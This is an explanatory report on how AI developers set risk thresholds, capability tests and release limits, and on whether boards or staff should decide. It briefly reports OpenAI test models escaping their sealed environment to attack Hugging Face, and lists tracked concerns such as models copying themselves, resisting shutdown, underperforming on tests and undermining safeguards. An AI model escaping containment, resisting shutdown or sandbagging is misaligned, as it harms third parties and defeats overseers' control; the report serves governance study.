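# How AI developers set internal risk thresholds and deployment limits without board-level direction

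## The people and documents behind a release decision

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Before releasing a model to the public, and increasingly before letting its own engineers use it, a developer has to judge how much danger the model could add and decide which protections would make that danger acceptable. Employees work out much of the detail of these decisions within an outline set by laws and directors. They write the tests, pick the scores that count as a warning and propose the terms of release.

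Board-level direction here means an instruction from the board of directors, given before a decision, on how much risk to accept or what a model may do. A board has a weaker role when it approves a document its staff drafted or reads a report afterward.

### Who does what

The board of directors is the highest authority in a company. It meets at intervals and appoints a chief executive to run the company between meetings. A board committee is a small group of directors with a narrower job. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, oversees the company's decisions about dangerous models. OpenAI's first safety framework (2023) made the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, the default decision-maker and gave the board the power to reverse a decision.

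A safety team does the technical work. OpenAI's 2023 framework assigned it to a Preparedness team, which had to design and run tests, forecast new dangers and send a monthly report to executives and the board. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that it still exists.

A safety advisory body reviews the safety team's work and recommends whether to proceed. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of senior staff from across the company. Under the 2023 text, executives appoint its members and chair and can make decisions without it. OpenAI stated explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster". Its influence therefore depends on executives wanting its advice and on a written record that would show if they had ignored it.

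Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created a similar checking role for one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure that the company carries out its safety policy (Anthropic, 2023). The officer reports each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

### Where the frameworks came from

All of these people work from a frontier safety framework, a developer's written policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and decision procedures. The framework's main commitment is that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will put certain protections in place before training the model further or releasing it.

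Anthropic credits the idea to an outside nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, whose testing arm later became the separate organisation METR. Anthropic was the first major developer to adopt it, on 19 September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its protections fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic noted that the comparison was imperfect because the higher AI levels, unlike the highest biosafety levels, describe things that don't yet exist. The company therefore defined only the level it had reached and the next one up, and promised to define each further level before reaching it. The board had to approve any changes to the policy.

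OpenAI published its own framework on 18 December 2023. The framework rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Although OpenAI described these levels as "speculative", it allowed itself to release only models rated medium or below after safeguards.

Governments made the practice a general expectation at a summit in Seoul. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", explain how they set them, and assign roles and responsibilities. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all in the extreme case. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own limits, though it should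 take input from "trusted actors" such as its home government.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, and all twelve had some accountability provision. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe how they define their thresholds. The EU's code of practice asks for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In the passages that METR quotes, both let the developer decide where to set the thresholds. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document for these legal duties and keeps its own framework as the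 foundation.

The frameworks change often. Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). OpenAI issued its second in April 2025 and was preparing another by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The largest reversal is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the world may be less safe.

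### One model, from training to release

Suppose a developer is about to train a model called Larch and follows the steps in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Larch and its test results are imaginary, but the figures attributed to real companies are real.

Before training starts, the company's leaders have some sense of how much risk they would accept in exchange for Larch's capabilities. This is their risk tolerance, and at this stage nobody has translated it into something measurable. It may never be more than a shared feeling in a meeting. METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its comparison that there is no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

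A risk threshold states the leaders' tolerance as a likelihood and a severity. Larch's might be one chance in 100,000 per year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people. Aviation regulators can set such figures for catastrophic failures per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls risk thresholds the most direct measure, but a hard one to use because AI developers lack such records. OpenAI sets the severity at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It describes likelihood only in words, requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

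Nobody can calculate Larch's risk with confidence, so the company uses capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a described ability of a model that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for each area it tracks, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Staff had to choose who counts as a novice, how much help is meaningful and which year to compare with. A later baseline includes better tools, so the same model adds less. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

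Someone must also choose which dangers to track. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Larch's ability to persuade will therefore not trigger the framework on its own, however strong it is.

Once training begins, staff need a rule for when to test. In 2023, Anthropic decided to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. It also decided to test every three months to catch later refinements. It aimed for its tests to trigger while a model still had one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become a real concern. A model that falls just short of the trigger at one test can therefore grow at most fourfold before the next, which still leaves it below the level of concern. OpenAI, three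 months after Anthropic, chose to test after every twofold increase. Testing at shorter intervals catches a jump in ability sooner but interrupts the work more often.

The automated tests come next. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that staff set in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Larch's safety team has chosen 70 per cent on a set of questions about failed laboratory procedures. In a real example, Anthropic's first policy treated success on 50 per cent of a list of tasks as an early sign that a model could copy itself and survive without human help.

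The score also depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, equips it with the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic counted whatever a model could do after further work costing less than 1 per cent of what its training cost. Some developers put less weight on fixed scores. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible, and Anthropic now writes that it cannot say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will be decisive.

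Larch scores 74 per cent. The safety team puts the score in a Capabilities Report, with notes on the test's weaknesses, and sends it to the advisory group. Whatever the score, the group can find that Larch has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" of slower evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. OpenAI tells the group to use "holistic judgment", so the members must decide for themselves how much contrary evidence would outweigh a score above the line. They ask for the deep dive and then conclude that Larch has reached High.

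That finding means the company must have safeguards in place before release. These are any measures that lower the chance or scale of harm, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits or security controls. Staff list the ways Larch could lead to disaster and match safeguards to each. They then decide how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. Larch's team decides that its filter must stop 99 of every 100 expert attempts to extract weapons advice. A Safeguards Report presents this evidence and assesses residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The advisory group has to judge whether the residual risk is small enough, and if the leaders never wrote down how much risk they would tolerate, the group has no figure to compare it with. The group also considers what rival developers' models already make possible, since that affects Larch's marginal risk,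 the risk it adds to what already exists.

Meanwhile the company's engineers want to use Larch for their own work, and this internal deployment needs a rule too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes moving a model from sealed research environments to employees and then to outside customers, with a safety review before each move. If a model has reached High in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework requires protections against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale" internal use, and somebody has to decide how many users count as large-scale.

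The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or propose different terms. For Larch, it proposes that anyone may use the model with the filter on, but only vetted laboratories may retrain it on their own data. This is a deployment limit, a rule on who may use a model, for what, with which tools and under which safeguards. The executives can reject the recommendation, but they accept it. The board's oversight committee reads the papers, but no director chose the 70 per cent and 99 in 100 figures or the test for a vetted laboratory.

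If Larch had reached Critical, the company would have needed safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release. OpenAI stated in April 2025 that it had no such model and expected to update its framework before it had one. Less than seventeen months later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, under definitions that staff had written for a hypothetical system.

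Larch's release raises three questions. The first is how the staff chose their figures and what evidence they had for them. The second is when such a choice becomes policy. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so the 99-in-100 standard could apply to Larch's successors even though nobody adopted it as a general rule. The third is who is accountable if the standard proves too low: the analyst who proposed it, the advisory group that let it stand, the executive who approved the release, or the directors who oversaw the process.

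## What boards decide and what they leave to staff

In the Larch example, a committee of directors read the papers on a release after the executives had accepted its terms. Directors can also get involved earlier and decide more, or stay out altogether, and staff have to settle whatever the directors leave open.

### Four degrees of involvement

A board is most involved when it sets the risk threshold itself. This is the only one of the four cases with board-level direction. Before Larch's training starts, the directors might fix the threshold at one chance in 100,000 per year. Safety staff would still write the tests and choose the scores, but they would have a limit to meet. A director could later ask them to show how a filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts keeps Larch within that limit.

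Directors may instead approve a framework that staff have written. The framework's wording then sets the risk tolerance, and directors can vote for it without learning how much risk it permits. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy described one capability threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into a single year. According to Anthropic, readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. The two differ because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. A director reading the February text could reasonably have understood it either way. In April, Anthropic settled on the rate of improvement.

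A board may also limit itself to overseeing decisions that executives make. It receives reports, asks questions and may be able to reverse a decision. Directors can use this formally strong power only if they hear about a decision in time and see some reason to doubt it. They usually rely on the people who prepared the reports for both.

Finally, a board may say nothing about a choice, often because nobody foresaw it. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's obligations as a charity, has pieced together what happened beforehand. Staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and staff repaired it and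 resumed testing three days later. Employees chose how closely to supervise the models and how soon to restart. It is not publicly known whether the directors had heard of the earlier escapes or given any instructions about them.

### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm in one area, such as cybersecurity, and derives its capability thresholds from it. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees appointed by management, defines these dangers by reviewing and approving the threat models. The group also decides whether the framework covers a particular model when this is unclear. Its members serve one-year terms, and its chair makes any final decision the group needs.

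At OpenAI, the group's recommendation on a release goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". That executive therefore decides how much risk to tolerate, and may never have to write the limit down. The same executive is responsible for giving the safety work enough money and staff.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require directors to approve a release beforehand or to vote on changes to the framework. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Section 5.1 requires the company to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and a director who wanted to reconstruct a decision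 afterwards would depend on those records. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, and may report suspected breaches.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document the company keeps for legal purposes, is updated slightly differently. Senior staff or the advisory group may propose updates, and the legal department runs the process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in the European Union. These directors oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes. European releases therefore come under a second board, whose role OpenAI also describes as oversight.

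Version 2 predates a restructuring that gave directors more power. In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a nonprofit-controlled public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board and owes its duty to the mission alone. It can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release. Not For Private Gain describes this as effectively a right to approve the corporation's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified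 that the committee formally asked for a delay twice.

The extent of that right is uncertain. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, and the document in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority is unpublished. The committee needs to understand a release to decide whether to halt it, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff of their own. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Not For Private Gain regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, so it interprets the agreements as a critic.

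Even at its strongest, this power only lets the committee stop particular models. The committee can block Larch without saying how much risk would have been acceptable, so staff preparing the next model would have to guess the limit from the refusal.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to Astra nearing the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The new version does not appear to have been public by 18 November. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September under the existing framework, which requires staff to halt development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The framework doesn't specify any itself, and Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising them when it needed them. In its November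 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Version 2 of the framework requires the group's review for every release it covers. The looser wording may only reflect the style of a blog post, but OpenAI will have to settle in the new framework whether the review is mandatory.

### Anthropic's board and its Trust

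Anthropic's directors have more control over the policy itself. Staff write it, but under a 2023 rule the directors must approve any changes, and they consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in the current version (3.4, July 2026) as similar to those in the previous policy.

The company bases decisions about its models on Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall danger they pose and explains whether the benefits to the world justify it. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the training or release plans that follow from it. However, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the models' low marginal risk.

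The rule sends the most contestable argument to the people least involved with the product. It also depends on someone recognising that a report relies "heavily" on that argument, and the people best placed to do so are the staff who write the report and the two officers who sign it. Sharma asks who ensures that the company obtains these approvals before proceeding, and how it would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the Trust.

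Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. Under the charter Anthropic proposed when it filed to go public in October 2026, the Trust elects a majority of the board. Since April it has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must brief it regularly.

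The filing also describes a safety and risk committee of the board, which helps oversee the safety and security of models. A company team analyses each new model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

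Anthropic's board has a role between approval and oversight. The company can act without its directors' agreement except in narrow circumstances. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe chosen by its directors.

### Other developers

Five other companies' 2025 frameworks assign release decisions to executives or internal committees. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. At Meta, a leadership team approves a model, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the plan for handling a dangerous capability goes to internal safety councils. xAI intended to name a "risk owner" responsible for managing each main risk. G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, gave the job to a "Frontier AI Governance Board". Its members are company officers,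 including the general counsel and the head of technology risk, so it is closer to OpenAI's advisory group than to a board of directors.

In these arrangements, directors mainly oversee management in the general way any board does. Companies often revise their frameworks, and later versions may give directors more to do.

### Should the board set the tolerance?

The argument for having the board set the risk tolerance is that accepting a risk to the public is a value judgement, that the body answerable for the company's purpose should make such judgements, and that boards are able to make them. If any of these claims is false, there is a case for leaving the decision to staff or for having someone outside the company make it.

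OpenAI's documents support the claim that risk thresholds depend on values. Its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, a level OpenAI chose so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention. The document OpenAI keeps for legal purposes includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The thresholds differ because they serve different purposes, and no test of a model could show which is right.

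A safety researcher might reply that the values and the science can't be separated so neatly. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If staff have to estimate a risk by judgement, a limit of one in 100,000 offers little protection, because they can meet it by making slightly more optimistic assumptions.

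This is a good objection to a bare number, but directors can also decide how confident staff must be before a release and whether an unresolved question counts for or against it. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry already take this form. A developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone has to decide how strong that argument must be. This is again a question of values, because it means weighing the harm of keeping a useful model from people who would benefit against the deaths that may result if the standard is too lax.

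Sharma imagines a company that has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity when its safety team asks for more testing. Sales staff want to launch, and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter's results. If the board will not make the trade-off, he argues, the safety team is left arguing with people whose targets depend on the launch. A chief executive who answers for those results is badly placed to decide alone how much danger people outside the company should bear. For models that could automate the work of whole research teams, Anthropic goes further and recommends internal controls that stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing the rules on how staff use the models.

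Directors have conflicts of interest too. Two new directors on both of OpenAI's boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, as Not For Private Gain notes. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain matters, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. These facts suggest giving authority to the part of the board with the least to gain from a release, such as OpenAI's nonprofit committee or Anthropic's Trust, rather than to the board as a whole, and protecting that body from removal by the people it restrains.

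Whether such people can make the judgement depends partly on their expertise. Thezvi calls Anthropic's Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Anthropic announced that one of the Trust's newest members is Ben Bernanke, an economist who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. A central banker cannot tell from a set of laboratory questions whether Larch could help someone make a weapon, so he would have to rely on the safety team to tell him whether the model stays within his limit.

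However, setting a limit and checking compliance with it require different knowledge. Running a central bank in a crisis, or a drug company, gives a person practice in weighing rare, severe harms against ordinary benefits, which helps in setting a limit. Checking compliance requires technical help that does not come through the chief executive, so the Trust's right to call for outside review matters more here than its members' backgrounds. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose what money, staff and access to the company's technology the committee receives. Without independent technical help, a board could still set a limit, but it would struggle to notice when the company exceeded it.

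Speed is a harder problem, because directors who insisted on approving each step would either delay routine work or decide too late. Anthropic issued five editions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. OpenAI's staff decided not to stop the hacking test, and only ten days later they restarted it after the crash. OpenAI's emergency procedure for fast-developing risks has the advisory group's chair work directly with executives and does not provide for a board meeting.

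A tolerance avoids some of this because directors set it in advance. They can attach instructions that staff apply without a board meeting, such as suspending any test in which a model leaves its sealed environment. Sharma recommends that boards specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can authorise an override. Anyone who overrides a pause should record the reasons before the release. He also suggests that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, since directors are unlikely to use a power that would cause a financial crisis. Advance instructions of this kind might have settled the question that OpenAI's staff faced on 27 June. They would not have covered dangers that nobody had thought of, and directors would have to revisit them at least as often as staff revise the thresholds.

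The remaining objection is that the people at risk have not consented. Someone living near the site of an attack did not appoint OpenAI's directors or Anthropic's trustees and cannot remove them. Both companies accept part of this objection. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that whether to let AI improve itself without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

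Defenders of a board-set tolerance can answer that, until a public authority sets the limit, somebody inside the company will accept the risk anyway. A written limit from named directors gives legislators and attorneys general something to challenge, which an unstated feeling among executives does not. Public officials can influence such decisions, as they did in the OpenAI restructuring, when the attorneys general negotiated what directors may consider. This is a sound reason to prefer directors to staff, but only in the meantime, and it doesn't give directors the right to accept a risk of mass death on other people's behalf.

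## How a safety team derives a threshold

A safety team needs a limit before it can interpret a test result, even when neither directors nor a regulator has set one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reported the same gap. It added that developers still set a tolerance through the safeguards they choose, though most outsiders cannot make it out.

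The two papers and OpenAI's frameworks together suggest an order of work. Staff choose the harms to guard against, write a threat model, decide how much risk to tolerate, identify the capability that would exceed that tolerance, choose tests for it, set the scores that would indicate it, and add a safety margin. A team may start in the middle. Each step involves a value judgment that experiments can't settle, and staff have to make it if nobody above them has.

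### Choosing the harms

OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: staff can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: staff have tests, or can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would meet the company's definition of severe.
- Net new: the same kind of attacker could not achieve the outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
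- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would suffer the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

Other developers use similar criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of its members' practice, lists four features of the risks that belong in a framework: the model adds to the danger, the harm is severe and widespread, the path to it is credible, and the harm is sudden or irreversible. The list omits measurability, which is the most debatable of OpenAI's criteria. A team needs something to measure, but a risk can be just as serious when no test for it exists.

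A safety team has to make a value judgement about how much a danger should count while nobody can test for it, as OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows. In 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked areas to a group it calls Research Categories. It reasoned that an attacker would need hard-to-obtain fissile material and specialised equipment, and that staff cannot fully study the subject without access to classified information. The same group includes a model's ability to work for long periods without direction, to copy itself and resist shutdown, to underperform deliberately on tests, and to undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI promises more research on all of these, and some of them affect the safeguards it requires for a model that is High or Critical in another area, but none has a High or Critical threshold of its own.

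Staff also had to decide who was responsible for addressing persuasion risks. OpenAI argued that many of these risks call for a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the 2025 framework, thezvi agreed that society must respond but did not think this excused the company. OpenAI returned to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework, a legal document published in May 2026 that covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and has not yet set any tiers for it.

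A threshold must also specify how severe a harm has to be, and OpenAI uses two levels. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Fortune (2026) reports that California law defines catastrophic risk by the lower figures, so legislators appear to have set that level and OpenAI the higher one.

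An attack that killed 300 people would count under the legal document but fall short of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. The British government's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, falls between the two, classing an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds in damage. Whoever picks the number decides how many people must be at risk before the company will hold back a product.

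### Writing the threat model

The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to build a threat model. Analysts can begin with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might help cause it. They can also begin with a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. Good threat modelling combines both. Analysts consult specialists, forecast when abilities will arrive, study earlier technologies and rehearse attacks in tabletop exercises. The resulting scenarios specify the attacker, the tasks the attacker must complete, the abilities that would help and the other tools involved.

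Campos and colleagues recommend breaking each scenario into steps small enough for staff to estimate the probability of each. Nuclear engineers already do this with event trees, which follow the consequences of an initial fault forward, and fault trees, which work backward from an accident to its possible causes. OpenAI considers disasters caused by a malicious user separately from those a misaligned model causes on its own, because different safeguards apply to each.

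Staff make a value judgement when they decide which harms to attribute to the company. Koessler and colleagues start with the legal "but for" test, which counts any harm that would not have happened without the model. They find it too broad on its own, because a general-purpose model contributes a little to a great many events. A narrower rule would count only harms that stem directly from developing or using the model, which would include harm to the victims of a cyberattack but not to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Staff also have to choose the period over which they count harms. Twelve months would suit a company's yearly planning but would miss an attack by a group that needed several years to build a biological weapon.

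A threat model can also miss a route, so Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended testing for dangers nobody has listed. In their example, a team that considered only what a model learned in training would overlook the help it could give after reading very long documents supplied by the user. They would let a developer exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply, and only with a written justification.

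### Setting the tolerance

A threat model describes how a disaster could happen, and a tolerance sets the maximum acceptable frequency of such disasters. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies had mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and had focused less on how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, because would-be attackers may never get access to the model or society may strengthen its defences.

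A regulator can choose an acceptable level of risk by looking at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, by copying a figure from another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied a figure.

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. That is about one such failure in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

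British and Swiss limits on the risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000. For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators treated a risk of one in 10,000 per year as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. The Swiss environment office, whose limits cover fixed installations and tunnels, sets the corresponding limits at one in a billion and one in 100 billion. The activities differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. A team that borrowed a limit for AI from another industry could therefore find an established figure to support almost any conclusion.

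British workplace safety rules require operators to do more than stay within a limit. Under an approach that began with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an operator whose risk falls between unacceptable and broadly acceptable must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics say the rule is vague and leads to harmful caution. If an AI developer adopted it, a safety team could not stop improving a filter just because the filter had met its target.

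In all these cases a public body sets the figure or the principle, and companies must comply. Campos and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than any airline or manufacturer, decides how often catastrophic failures may happen. They think regulators should do the same for AI through a democratically legitimate process. Until then, they want developers to write down a tolerance, consult the public and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. They accept that severity may be hard to quantify at first, and suggest a limit such as a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

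Staff who set the figure themselves have to decide how to weigh possible deaths against benefits, how much expense and delay a reduction in risk is worth, and how cautious to be when all the estimates are uncertain. Maritime regulators weighed deaths against benefits using a ratio from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery may never become revenue for the developer.

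### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose the team behind the imaginary model Larch uses a looser tolerance and a weaker filter than before. Every number in the example is invented.

The team will tolerate one chance in 1,000 per year that Larch enables a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that 50 would-be attackers will make one attempt each in a year and that a tenth of them will use Larch, which gives five attempts. It assumes that these attackers would have almost no chance of success without the model. When success is rare, the yearly chance of an attack is very close to the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate of each. The permitted success rate is therefore:

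0.001 ÷ (50 × 0.1) = 0.0002, or one in 5,000

If safeguards stop 95 per cent of the attempts, only a twentieth of them benefit from the model, and the team can tolerate a more capable one:

0.0002 ÷ 0.05 = 0.004, or one in 250

The limit moves in step with the tolerance:

| Tolerance per year (invented) | Permitted success rate without safeguards | Permitted success rate if safeguards stop 95% of attempts |
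|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |

A tenfold change in tolerance moves the limit tenfold, and so does a tenfold error in the number of attackers. The claim about safeguards matters almost as much. If the filter stopped 99 per cent of attempts instead of 95 per cent, a fifth as many would get through, and the permitted rate would rise from 0.004 to 0.02. The number of attackers is a question of fact, but the team will not know whether it is 50 or 500, so it has to decide whether to plan for the likely number or the worrying one.

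If a mass-casualty attack means 1,000 deaths, Larch's tolerance is ten times the level British regulators called unacceptable for dangerous cargo. Adopting their limit would cut the permitted rate from 0.004 to 0.0004. The Swiss limit would cut it to four in a billion, which no experiment could distinguish from zero. The tolerance also covers only one model. If ten developers each allowed themselves one chance in 1,000, the public would face about one in 100.

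The team next has to translate the success rate into a capability by working out what a model would need to do for its users to succeed that often. OpenAI's biological tests follow five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to release. Suppose that an attacker must complete all five, that each is equally hard, and that success at one does not affect the others. An overall rate of 0.004 then corresponds to about a one-in-three chance at each stage, because (1/3)⁵ is roughly 0.004. Larch would breach the limit once it raised a novice's chance of success above a third at every stage.

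In the same calculation, small changes in the estimate for each stage produce large changes in the overall risk. Making the tolerance ten times stricter lowers the limit at each stage only from 33 per cent to 21 per cent. If experts put each stage at 25 per cent when the truth is 33, they will underestimate the overall risk by a factor of about four. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to a different assessor, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the total toward a convenient answer. This offers less protection if the assessors are all too optimistic, because their errors multiply.

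### How OpenAI describes the capability

OpenAI does not publish a calculation of this kind for its capability thresholds. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger. A Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. The specific definitions, in simplified form, are:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
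| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by model generations arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |

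None of the six definitions contains a probability. They use words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably" where Larch's case had a tolerance, and staff decide what those words mean.

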